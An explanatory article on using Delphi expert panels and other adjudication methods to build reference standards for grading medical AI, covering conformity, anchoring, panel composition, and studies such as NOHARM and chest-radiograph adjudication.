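# Expert Delphi panels for grading medical AI: conformity, anchoring and panel composition

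## What a Delphi panel is and where it enters the grading of medical AI

A Delphi panel is a group of experts, called panellists, who rate the same items anonymously in two or more rounds. A facilitator, either one person or a research team, writes the items, collects the ratings and sends the panellists a summary of the group's ratings between rounds, called feedback. Doctors use these panels when they have to decide something that trials have not settled, such as which patients should have an operation or what a guideline should recommend.

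Researchers now also use the method to judge whether chatbots' replies to medical questions, such as those about a symptom or a drug, are correct, safe or harmful. Many of these questions have no single textbook answer, and two competent doctors will mark the same reply differently. A Delphi panel turns their separate marks into one verdict, but that verdict may be no better than the original marks, because people can reach agreement without learning anything new about the question.

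### From bombing estimates to medicine

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force after the Second World War. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes a RAND study of November 1951 in which seven experts estimated, by questionnaire, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to do irreparable damage to the United States. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) dates the repeated rounds to 1953, when Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added "iteration with controlled feedback" to RAND's earlier work on pooling opinions. The first journal article on the method, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), gave its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The name refers to the Greek oracle, and Dalkey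 thought it a poor choice because there was little oracular about the procedure.

Technology forecasters were the first to use the Delphi method. Medicine followed, and from the 1980s was its biggest user, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023).

### The four features and what each should prevent

Dalkey designed the procedure to counter the faults of committees. Psychologists had found that the person who talks most sways a group, even though how much people talk correlates very little with how much they know. Much of what people say in meetings serves their own interests or the group's instead of helping to solve the problem, and Dalkey called this noise. Members also conform to the majority, as Solomon Asch had shown in experiments where people gave plainly wrong answers about the length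 of lines after hearing others give them.

Delphi panels keep responses anonymous to prevent one person from dominating the discussion. Panellists answer alone and do not know who gave which rating, so a professor's 2 carries no more weight than a junior doctor's 8. MacFarlane and Zierhut (2025), in *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, add that panellists can hold unpopular views or change their minds without losing face.

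Repeated rounds let panellists correct answers they gave after misreading an item or overlooking a fact. Most published panels stop after two or three rounds. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that more rounds lead panellists to drop out and can produce "forced consensus", in which some of those who stay change an answer just to finish.

Controlled feedback reduces noise by limiting communication between panellists to what the facilitator sends. In the RAND experiments, this was usually the median (the middle answer) and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Many later panels add written reasons or each panellist's own earlier rating.

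Dalkey used the statistical summary to guard against pressure to conform. The group's answer is a number computed from everyone's final ratings, so dissenters don't have to give way or sign a joint statement, and the final ratings may still vary widely. That protection weakens when a study aims for consensus and sets a consensus rule, such as "75% of ratings in the top third of the scale". Such rules are now common. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 health studies that sought consensus and found that 81% defined it as a percentage of panellists agreeing.

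### The RAND/UCLA scale

The best-known medical version dates from the mid-1980s, when researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles wanted to measure how often doctors performed procedures that patients did not need. They could not work this out from randomised trials, because trials rarely cover a patient's particular mix of symptoms, history and test results. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the procedure they developed.

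Panellists receive a review of the evidence and a list of patient descriptions, often hundreds of them. For each description, they rate the procedure from 1 to 9 without considering cost. The scale runs from 1, where the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, to 9, where the benefits greatly outweigh the harms. A 5 is designed to mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge.

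Panellists do the first round of ratings at home. For the second, they meet for a day or two with a moderator, and each has a sheet showing the spread of first-round ratings and their own rating. They discuss the items they disagreed on, then rate again individually. This brings back the face-to-face meeting that Dalkey had tried to eliminate. Fitch and colleagues argue that a good moderator can largely control the biases of such a meeting, and RAND's own early evidence against discussion was not strong. In one of Dalkey's experiments, the questionnaire group came closer to the truth on 13 of 20 questions and the discussion group on 7, a difference that was not statistically significant on its own.

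Fitch and colleagues are firm that the purpose is to detect agreement and not to produce it. The second round should separate real clinical disagreement from the sort that comes from fatigue or from two people picturing different patients. The classic rules for a panel of nine are these:

- Agreement: no more than two panellists rate outside the third of the scale (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) that contains the median.
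- Disagreement: at least three panellists rate in 1–3 and at least three in 7–9.

An item is appropriate if its median rating is from 7 to 9, uncertain if it is from 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is from 1 to 3. Any item with disagreement is uncertain, whatever its median. Three invented sets of ratings show how the rules work.

| Nine ratings | Median | Outside the median's third | In 1–3 | In 7–9 | Result |
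|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Agreement: appropriate |
| 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 6 | Neither: appropriate |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Disagreement: uncertain |

Readers of such studies tend to miss that an item can be labeled "appropriate" without agreement, as in the middle row. The label depends only on the median and the absence of disagreement. The thresholds are conventions that RAND's researchers settled on after trying several. Under one of the stricter versions, a single 1 and a single 9 were enough for disagreement, which would change the first row from agreement to disagreement. Larger panels have higher thresholds. With 11 to 13 members, disagreement takes four ratings at each end, and agreement allows up to three outside the third of the scale containing the median. With 14 to 16 members, the numbers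 are five and four.

The RAND/UCLA scale was made for rating medical actions, and an AI's reply is not quite an action. A reply can be true in every sentence and still be bad advice for the person who asked. A study that has panellists rate "accuracy" from 1 to 9 therefore uses the scale's arithmetic, but its ratings mean something different.

### Three jobs for a panel in AI grading

Suppose a doctor asks an AI what starting dose of gabapentin to give an 82-year-old woman with nerve pain and poor kidney function. The AI recommends 300 mg three times a day. The kidneys clear gabapentin from the body, and too much of it makes people drowsy and liable to fall. (The case and its ratings are invented.) A Delphi panel could do any of three things here.

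A Delphi panel could choose the questions and the grading criteria without seeing the AI's reply. For example, the panellists might rate whether a question about starting doses in kidney disease belongs in the test, and whether a reply should have to give a safe dose, check kidney function and warn about falls. If they leave out the check on kidney function, an AI that never asks about the kidneys will lose no marks for it.

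A panel could set the reference standard, the answer that will count as correct. Without seeing the model's reply, the panellists rate several possible starting doses for this patient. For example, 100 mg at night might get a median rating of 8, and 300 mg three times a day a median of 2 with no disagreement. A mistake in the standard affects the grading of every model tested on the question. No panel is needed where a trial or an official dosing table already settles the answer.

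A panel could instead score the AI's output, judging how far each reply departs from the standard and how much harm could follow. A mistake here misgrades one reply. If the standard is clear enough, the scoring may not need a panel.

Studies that mention "a Delphi process" in their abstracts may have used it for different purposes. *Evaluating the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Safety of ChatGPT for Caregivers Seeking Information* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Delphi rounds to choose its questions, but the experts then scored the answers independently. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* and *Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots* used panels to choose criteria. The second reduced 26 candidate indicators to 17 through two rounds and an online meeting. Consensus on questions or criteria does not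 make the scores a chatbot later receives a consensus judgment.

Yilanci, Anjary and Adleh (2026), in *Assessing the Credibility of ChatGPT on Temporomandibular Disorders*, used a Delphi panel to score nine answers from ChatGPT 3.5, by then a very old model. Fourteen specialists in jaw joint disorders rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and adherence to guidelines, saw the mean and range of the group's scores, and then rated the answers again. Consensus required at least 70% of them to agree on a score. Yilanci and colleagues also call the resulting ratings "expert-validated benchmarks" and compare them with ratings from 115 dentists and students, so the same numbers are both the AI's grades and the standard for judging the dentists' and students' ratings.

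The problem with merging the two jobs is that panellists read a fluent answer without first writing down what a correct one would contain. In the gabapentin case, a panellist who would have proposed 100 mg at night may judge 300 mg three times a day to be a little high but acceptable. The published guidelines gave the jaw specialists some basis for judgement independent of the AI's text, at least for one of their three scales. Yilanci and colleagues conclude that including specialists could have made the evaluation more precise, which is odd because their panel consisted of 14 specialists.

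### Conformity, anchoring and composition bias

Whichever job the panel does, its agreement can mislead in two ways. The feedback may make the ratings converge without improving the experts' judgement, and the result may depend on whom the facilitator invited.

Two mechanisms can produce the convergence. Conformity means moving one's rating towards the group's view because the group holds it, without any new reason or fact. On a ward round, a junior doctor suspects a clot in the lung, hears four colleagues say pneumonia, and writes down pneumonia although nobody has mentioned a new finding. Anchoring means that a number or answer seen beforehand draws a later judgement towards it. A midwife who has just read a colleague's estimate of 300 ml of blood loss puts it at 350 ml, when without seeing that estimate she would have said 600 ml. Anchoring doesn't require a group, since the number may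 come from one colleague, an AI, or the panellist's own earlier rating.

Conformity, anchoring and a change of mind for a good reason look alike in a panel's results, because each appears as a shift towards the median that the facilitator sent round. Anonymity only partly protects against conformity and anchoring, because it hides who holds the majority view but not what that view is.

In *Delphi*, a RAND paper, Dalkey (1967) named three causes of convergence (social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information passed on in the feedback) and admitted that nobody yet knew how much each contributed. In one small experiment, 23 people answered twenty almanac-style factual questions, received feedback and answered again. A control group of 11 answered the same questions twice with no feedback, not even a reminder of their own first answers. Except on two questions, the control group converged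 about as much as the feedback group, and its second answers were just as accurate. Much of the convergence therefore came from rethinking the questions. Feedback still had some effect. With it, the middle half of the second answers fell inside the range of the first on all twenty questions, compared with only thirteen without it. A medical panel that reports more agreement in round two but has no such control group cannot tell which cause produced it. Extra agreement that brings no gain in accuracy or relevant information is artificial convergence.

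Dalkey's larger experiments, in the spring and summer of 1968, were more encouraging. Students' answers to almanac questions converged over the rounds, and more often than not the group median moved closer to the truth. But agreement on a single question only weakly predicted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.26 between the spread of the answers and the size of the group's error. Sackman (1974), also at RAND, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, and wanted more rigorous questionnaire methods to replace it.

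Some panellists may also side more or less with the majority just to end the survey, as Schifano and Niederberger point out.

Composition bias is a distortion of the panel's result caused by over- or under-representing certain specialties, settings or interests. Imagine a hospital committee that decides when a patient with chest pain can safely go home. If only cardiologists sit on it, they will think of the patients they see, most of whom another doctor already found worrying, and nobody will represent the far larger number whose pain turns out to be a strained muscle. More rounds don't correct this, because the feedback never includes the missing view. Deciding to invite experts doesn't settle whom to invite, because the Delphi literature has no firm definition of "expert", as MacFarlane and Zierhut note. They add that renown, a common criterion, tends to favour people whom medicine's hierarchies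 have already favoured.

A recent RAND/UCLA panel shows how easily a panel's membership can become skewed. Goetschi, Schönenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Quality Indicators for the Pharmacological Management of Chronic Non-Cancer Pain*, wanted a diverse and international group to judge how hospitals should use painkillers in older patients. They searched mainly their own professional networks and published articles, approached 52 experts and recruited 22. Half were pharmacists, six were physicians and five were nurses. Seventeen worked in Switzerland, four in Germany and one in Qatar. The final indicators include a category for metamizole, a painkiller commonly used in Swiss and German hospitals but long off the market in the United States. The indicators can still be right for Bern, where the researchers work, but a Boston hospital that used them to grade an AI's advice on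 pain relief would be judging it by another country's prescribing habits.

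## Choosing between independent ratings, majority vote and feedback rounds

Instead of running a Delphi panel, researchers who want doctors to grade an AI's replies can collect a single round of ratings or settle differences in a simpler way. Practice varies widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covered 36 approved AI products that read eye images, whose accuracy had been tested on 167 datasets. Of these datasets, 17% were labelled by a single grader, 26% by two and 25% by three or more; the number was not reported for the rest. When graders differed, some teams took a vote, some had the graders discuss the case, and some asked a senior clinician to decide. Resolving differences between raters, whether by discussion, further rounds or an additional expert, is called adjudication.

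### Five procedures and their errors

Take the gabapentin reply again. Three doctors rate the AI's advice, 300 mg three times a day, on the RAND/UCLA scale and give it 2, 7 and 7. The doctor who gave the 2 noticed the woman's poor kidney function, and the other two read past it. (These ratings are invented too.)

A single round of blinded ratings takes the least effort. Each of the three doctors reads each item once, at any time that suits them, and rates it without seeing the others' ratings. The researchers keep all three ratings. Because no rating can have moved towards the group, a gap between 2 and 7 is a fair record of how far the doctors differ. But a researcher who sees one 2 and two 7s can't tell whether the doctor who gave the 2 spotted a danger, misread the item or tends to grade strictly. Averaging the ratings cancels some of the random error, but it doesn't correct for a fact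 that most of the doctors overlooked.

Once three people have rated, a majority vote takes no extra work from the raters, and it removes one-off slips. But in the gabapentin case it also discards the only informed rating, because the two doctors who missed the kidney result outvote the one who saw it. Whether a majority vote helps depends on how likely each rater is to miss the finding. Suppose three radiologists each have a 30% chance of missing a fracture, independently of one another. The majority then misses it 22% of the time, which is better than one reader. If the fracture is so faint that each radiologist misses it 60% of the time, the majority misses it 65% of the time, which is worse.

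Researchers can instead count a fracture as present if any reader reports it. That rule would miss the faint fracture only 22% of the time, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each reader wrongly reports a fracture in 5% of healthy chests, at least one of the three does so in 14% of them.

Majority voting also needs enough voters, and most cases in HealthBench, OpenAI's large collection of health conversations and doctors' grades, have too few. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that 94% of the benchmark's 29,511 graded cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are ties.

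A tie-breaking expert is a senior colleague who reviews only the items that two doctors rate differently. In *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*, for instance, a senior retinal consultant at each reading centre settled the differences between two gradings. This saves the senior colleague time. But if both doctors make the same mistake, the senior never sees it, and the result on every disputed item reflects one person's opinion and quirks. A senior who sees the two earlier grades first may also anchor on them.

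*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compared grading by a single reader, by a vote and with a tie-breaker. Experienced readers graded photographs of 129 eyes by each method, then repeated each method from start to finish. Agreement between the two runs was measured with weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and which penalises large gaps more than small ones. All three methods scored above 0.8, and the vote scored highest, but these scores don't show whether the grades were correct, because a method can repeat its mistakes. The vote also classed 11% of the eyes as ungradable, against 1.5% for the other two methods, so Domalpally and colleagues preferred the tie-breaker. The readers all had more than ten years' experience and used a fixed 12-step scale, which would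 make any method look repeatable.

Some teams save more money by using the AI as one of the two readers. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, which drew on a national screening programme, accepted a grade without adjudication when the algorithm and the human grader agreed. Ong and colleagues describe other studies in which one person graded every case and an adjudicator saw only those where the AI differed. This biases the test towards the AI, because a bleed that both the AI and the human miss goes into the reference standard as a correct answer. And since the adjudicator sees only the disagreements, which would otherwise count against the AI, adjudication can raise the AI's score or leave it unchanged but never lower it.

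A Delphi panel proper uses anonymous rounds with comments. If the doctor who gave the 2 writes "poor kidney function, this dose will accumulate", the other two can check the case and correct themselves, which they couldn't do with a vote alone. Such comments help people learn. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Huang, 2020) reports a trial with ten non-specialist eye-care professionals. Participants who saw their mistakes and also read experts' discussions of difficult images understood the correct diagnosis better than those who saw only their mistakes.

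Feedback rounds require panellists to reread each disputed item and wait for the last person to finish. They also allow conformity, which blinded ratings rule out. For example, one doctor might rate an item 2 because of the patient's kidneys, while two others rate it 7. If the first doctor writes no comment and then sees the 7s, that doctor may wonder what the others know and move to 5. The panel then loses the only rating that took the kidneys into account.

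A live meeting is the fastest way to exchange reasons, since people can point at the image and ask each other questions, but it is also the hardest to arrange. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, first tried meetings with three technologists who classify sleep stages from brain-wave recordings. The technologists joked about each other's grading styles, and the discussion leaned towards whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert. A video call had similar problems, and scheduling looked impossible for a large study. The team moved to a website that hid names and backgrounds and let one expert at a time review the disputed recordings. The pilot's written comments contained almost no remarks about other people.

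### How adjudication entered AI testing

The web procedure that radiologists and others now use grew out of work on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Specialists grade it from photographs on a five-step scale, from none to proliferative, the stage at which new vessels grow. The grade depends heavily on microaneurysms, bulges in the vessel walls so small that even a good grader can miss them.

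In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) asked three retina specialists to grade photographs independently, then discuss every photograph they disagreed on until they reached consensus. After discussion, the specialists graded 210 of 1,813 gradable photographs as showing moderate or worse disease. Each specialist had identified between 74% and 82% of those 210 when working alone. A majority vote of their initial grades would have identified 88%. It would have missed the other 25, which were identified only through discussion, and would have graded 22 of them as showing no retinopathy.

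Conformity cannot easily explain those 25. If the specialists had simply given way to the majority, their final grades would have matched the vote, but the two differed on 113 photographs. The final grade was more severe on 97 of these, as one would expect if one specialist saw a lesion and showed it to the others. However, a forceful colleague in a live session could produce the same pattern, and the same three people supplied both the first and final grades. Krause and colleagues report these percentages as sensitivity, a word that implies a known truth. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, advises researchers without a proper reference standard to replace such words with "agreement".

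A comparison with three general ophthalmologists gives better evidence that the disputes were about visible facts. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs, and a specialist reviewed each one to find the cause. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the differences. Another 20% came from artifacts such as dust on the lens, which can look just like disease, and 16% came from confusing microaneurysms with small bleeds. Pointing out that the same speck appears in the same place in different patients' photographs largely settles whether it is an artifact.

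The specialists also found grey areas in the official definitions, such as how many bleeds make a moderate case severe, and agreed on sharper boundaries as they went. All three said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in the clinic. But these boundaries are partly a local convention, and another three specialists might draw them differently.

The choice of standard also affected the AI's measured performance. Krause and colleagues compared an older algorithm with their new one using the area under the curve, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new algorithm scored 0.986 against both standards, but the older one scored 0.952 against the specialists' majority vote and 0.942 against the adjudicated grades. Some of the older algorithm's wrong answers had counted as correct under the majority vote. Because adjudication takes so much time, the team adjudicated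 only 0.22% of the photographs used in development. They kept these for tuning and trained the algorithm mostly on ordinary grades.

Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three retina specialists adjudicate the same 499 images. One panel met in person, and four worked remotely, with each specialist reviewing the disputed images in turn. The remote panels' grades agreed closely with the in-person panel's, with a weighted kappa between 0.92 and 0.96. Two of the remote panels also filled in a checklist of the features they saw, and they settled their disputes in fewer rounds. For this task at least, meeting in person added little over remote rounds, and different specialists set nearly the same boundaries between grades.

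Sleep recordings were harder. Schaekermann and colleagues divided 36 experts into panels of three and gave each panel one night's recording, cut into 30-second windows. The experts disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows. Each expert in turn then reviewed the disputed windows and had to cite a rule from the official guidelines. After three rounds, 37% of the disagreements remained. The team paid $112.50 for the independent grading and one review, which it estimated at about three hours' work. Early users of the website sometimes changed their classification without reading the discussion. A panellist who sees the others' votes but skips their reasons can base a change only on which classification has the majority. The team responded by making the discussion open automatically.

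### Chest radiographs: six findings, six results

These studies leave open whether adjudication is better than a vote in general or only for certain kinds of finding. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) examined both methods for six findings on the same 1,100 chest radiographs from five hospitals in India. The findings were airspace opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), fractures, nodules and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

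Six radiologists first labelled each image independently, three from each of two separate groups that had nine members in total. The three from each group then saw one another's labels and comments, without names, and labelled the image again, for up to two more rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority label was used. The two groups never communicated, so each served as a replicate panel for the other, meaning a second panel recruited under the same rules that rates the same items without seeing the first panel's results. This method could require up to nine readings per image from each panel, compared with three for a majority vote without feedback.

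Duggan and colleagues measured agreement between the two panels using Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa runs from 0 for no reliability to 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement within a panel would have been a poor measure of success, since discussion almost always raises it. The first column of figures compares one reader from each panel, and the other columns compare the panels' joint verdicts.

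| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader reports it | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pulmonary edema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority vote beat single readers on every finding. Adjudication clearly improved on the vote for only two of the six findings, fractures and edema. The gain for cardiomegaly was 0.02, opacity and pneumothorax changed little, and nodules got slightly worse. The abstract lists pneumothorax among the findings that adjudication helped, which is true only in comparison with single readers. It omits edema, which had the largest gain over the vote.

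Readers disagree about fractures because some of them overlook the fracture. A radiologist who misses a cracked rib will usually accept it once someone points it out, and in the first panel every disputed fracture was eventually graded as present. The table also shows that the panels didn't need to discuss fractures, because counting one as present whenever any reader reported it gave an alpha of 0.75, as good as adjudication, with a third of the maximum number of readings.

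Radiologists disagree about edema and cardiomegaly because they set different thresholds. They see the same heart, for example, but have to decide whether it is large enough to count. Sometimes a measurement could settle this. One radiologist in the minority measured the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's and convinced the other two. With edema, both panels became stricter as they talked and reported fewer cases than before, which brought them closer together. As with the retina specialists, agreement between the panels would have stayed at the majority vote's 0.30 if the minority had simply given way. Agreement after adjudication was 0.44, which is still poor, and some of the improvement may come simply from looking twice, since Duggan and colleagues had no group that looked at the images a second time without comments.

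With airspace opacity, the radiologists could all see the patch but disagreed about what it was, because infection, fluid and collapsed lung can look alike on a plain radiograph. Discussion usually produced an answer within each panel, but it did not make the two panels' answers more alike, because no radiologist had information that would settle the question. Duggan and colleagues suggest that a vote may be enough here and that some cases need another kind of scan.

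Grading nodules involved all three problems. The second panel developed a habit of answering "hedge" for doubtful spots where the first panel answered "absent". Duggan and colleagues counted "hedge" as present, so the panels' results diverged. The panels also reached opposite conclusions about one disputed pneumothorax after each had discussed it.

The panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds. For opacity and nodules, however, comparison with the second panel suggests that most of the new agreement was artificial convergence. Anyone who had run only one panel would have missed this and concluded that adjudication worked well for every finding. The comparison is limited because no CT scans were available to confirm the findings, and two panels with similar training can agree on the same mistake.

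### NOHARM: three ratings and no feedback

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used no feedback rounds in *First, do NOHARM*, although medical advice gives doctors more to disagree about than a rib does. NOHARM, which they revised in 2026, tests how often an AI's advice could harm a patient. Its 100 basic cases cover ten specialties and come from messages in which general doctors at Stanford asked a specialist for advice, with details altered to protect the patients.

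For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. They merged 17,278 suggestions, good and bad, from eight language models into 4,249 options. Three physicians per case, at least two of them specialists, then rated every option without seeing each other's ratings. In total, 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings. These ratings became the reference standard, and an automated grader later compared each AI's reply with it.

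The scale combines the RAND/UCLA scale with the World Health Organization's grades of harm. For an appropriate option, a rating of 7 means that leaving it out would cause mild harm, 8 moderate harm and 9 severe harm. For inappropriate options, 1 indicates severe harm. Uncertain options are not graded for harm.

Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance, but by a loose definition that counts three ratings as concordant if the highest and lowest are no more than two points apart. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as concordant, even though they mean that omitting the option would cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. If physicians always recognized a good option but then chose 7, 8 or 9 at random, concordance would still be 100%. By a stricter measure, the ratings were identical or nearly so (for example, two 8s and a 9) in 84% of cases.

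The 95.5% also covers only the options classed as appropriate or inappropriate. It excludes the uncertain ones, where disagreement tends to concentrate. If an option's class follows its median, as in the RAND/UCLA method, ratings of 2, 5 and 8 make it uncertain, so the sharpest kind of disagreement is not counted. The figure therefore supports only the claim that the three physicians seldom differed by much on options their ratings clearly favoured or opposed. It provides little evidence about how far they agreed on severity.

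Under a separate rule for severity, an option counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops one level, to moderate. Ratings of 9, 9 and 8 therefore give moderate harm, whereas a majority vote would have given severe. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because judgements of severe harm are noisy and carry the most weight in the score. A severe error counts 24, a moderate one 8 and a mild one 1.

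Suppose, for illustration, that omitting a certain blood test is dangerous, and each of three physicians independently has an 80% chance of rating the omission severe. All three will do so only 51% of the time, but at least two will 90% of the time. For a harmless omission that each physician has a 10% chance of rating severe, a unanimity rule would wrongly count it as severe 0.1% of the time and a majority rule 2.8% of the time. Requiring unanimity therefore reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. It also becomes stricter with each added physician. With five, the dangerous omission would count as severe only 33% of the time.

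In the revised study, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the AI. Under a majority rule these percentages could stay the same or rise, but they could not fall, because every option that three physicians call severe is also one that two of them call severe. With an average of 42 options per case, even a few reclassified options could add a noticeable number of cases. The rule applies equally to all the AIs, and to the comparison in which the doctor does nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. So it matters more for the absolute rate than for who comes out ahead. A hospital that reads "2.9%" as the chance of dangerous advice should know that the threshold was unanimity. (The figure can also err the other way, since the automated grader often marks an action as omitted when the AI only implied it.)

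NOHARM used no feedback rounds, so a physician who spots a drug interaction cannot tell the other two, and their oversight can carry into the standard. Specialists did reduce some of the need for feedback by reviewing every case before the rating began. In 61% of cases, they made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details. Three physicians who read a complete case are less likely to picture different patients, and that alone removes a good deal of disagreement without anyone seeing another's rating.

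### When feedback is worth its risk

Borgohain and Mariathas offer some support for fixing the cases first. A separate group of physicians had labelled part of HealthBench by the kind of uncertainty in each conversation. Graders disagreed 28.0% of the time where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain. The last figure is surprising, because doctors often blame disagreement on the inherent ambiguity of medicine.

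The effect shouldn't carry too much weight, because these labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known cause. Differences in how strictly individual physicians grade explain only 2.4% of the variation in the marks themselves. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining variation comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently. If much of it does, the remedy is more raters, whose errors partly cancel, rather than a second round that encourages them to agree.

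The choice depends on why the raters differ, and a blinded first round with a short written reason for each rating is usually enough to find out. Feedback is worth its risk when one rater has noticed a fact that the others missed but can check for themselves, like the microaneurysm, the width of the heart or the woman's kidney result. The facilitator should send the reason along with the ratings, and any changes the raters then make are likely to be improvements. If false alarms do little harm, as may be the case with fractures, researchers can skip the feedback rounds and accept a finding that any one rater reports.

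Discussion can't supply a fact that is missing from the case. If the question doesn't give the woman's kidney function, one doctor will assume it is normal, another will assume it isn't because she is 82, and they may end up agreeing on a guess. The facilitator should add the missing information and collect new ratings.

Feedback helps much less when the doctors know the same facts but weigh them differently. Suppose all three have read the kidney result and agree that 100 mg at night is the safe dose, but one would rather not give an 82-year-old any drug that makes her drowsy, while the other two think untreated pain is worse. A second round tells them nothing new except that they are split two to one. Researchers learn more by keeping the three blinded ratings and reporting the split.

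## Choosing the panel: specialties, settings and numbers

When doctors know the same facts but weigh them differently, how a panel splits depends on whom the facilitator invited. In an invented example, an AI tells a 78-year-old woman with heart failure to stop two of her heart tablets until she gets over a stomach bug, because those tablets can damage the kidneys of a dehydrated patient. Seven general physicians who have treated such damage give the advice four 7s and three 8s on the RAND/UCLA scale. Two cardiologists rate it 2 and 3, because they have admitted patients whose tablets nobody restarted. The median is 7 and only two ratings fall outside the 7–9 range, so the advice counts as appropriate, with agreement.

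A second facilitator invites five cardiologists and four general physicians, who rate the same advice 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The median is now 3, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Under the rule, five ratings in 1–3 and four in 7–9 count as disagreement, so the advice is classed as uncertain. If every cardiologist gives a 2 or 3 and every general physician a 7 or 8, the conclusion of a nine-member panel depends only on how many cardiologists it includes.

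| Cardiologists | General physicians | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 9 to 7 | 7 or 8 | Agreement: appropriate |
| 3 or 4 | 6 or 5 | 7 or 8 | Disagreement: uncertain |
| 5 or 6 | 4 or 3 | 2 or 3 | Disagreement: uncertain |
| 7 to 9 | 2 to 0 | 2 or 3 | Agreement: inappropriate |

Replacing one general physician with a third cardiologist changes the rating from "appropriate" to "uncertain". We can't tell from these panels which specialty is right. The cardiologists may understand the tablets better, or they may be thinking only of the patients for whom the advice went wrong, since those who recovered and restarted their tablets had no reason to come back.

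### Doctors rate their own procedures higher

Researchers have found the same effect in real panels. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two nine-member panels that rated spinal manipulation for low back pain at RAND in 1990 and 1991. One panel was all chiropractors, who use manipulation in their own practice, and the other included both chiropractors and medical doctors. Both panels were more likely to rate an indication (a type of patient who might have the treatment) inappropriate than appropriate. But among the indications on which each panel's members agreed, the chiropractors rated 33% appropriate and the mixed panel 9%.

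Surgeons also tend to rate their own operations appropriate more often than mixed panels do. In *Appropriateness of cholecystectomy in the United Kingdom* (1991), Scott and Black asked a panel of surgeons and a mixed panel to rate indications for removing the gallbladder. The surgeons rated 29% appropriate and 27% inappropriate, while the mixed panel rated 13% appropriate and 50% inappropriate. In 1992, Leape and colleagues found a smaller gap for carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck. Surgeons rated 24% appropriate, and a mixed panel rated 14% appropriate.

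The same division appears within the mixed panels. In *Variations by specialty in physician ratings* (1996), Kahan, Park and colleagues sorted the members of five such panels into doctors who perform the procedure, doctors in related fields and primary care doctors. The table gives the percentage of indications that each group rated appropriate.

| Procedure | Doctors who perform it | Related fields | Primary care |
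|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic aneurysm surgery | 38 | 37 | 29 |
| Coronary angiography | 58 | 45 | 23 |
| Carotid endarterectomy | 34 | 16 | 14 |
| Cataract surgery | 53 | 54 | 40 |
| Heart bypass | 47 | 39 | 31 |
| Coronary angioplasty | 36 | 42 | 27 |

On average, the doctors who perform a procedure rated it about one point higher than the primary care doctors did. But for angioplasty, which widens a heart artery with a balloon, surgeons in the related group rated more indications appropriate than the cardiologists who perform it. Every panel except the cataract one had only two primary care doctors, so one unusually cautious doctor could account for much of the 23% for angiography in the primary care column.

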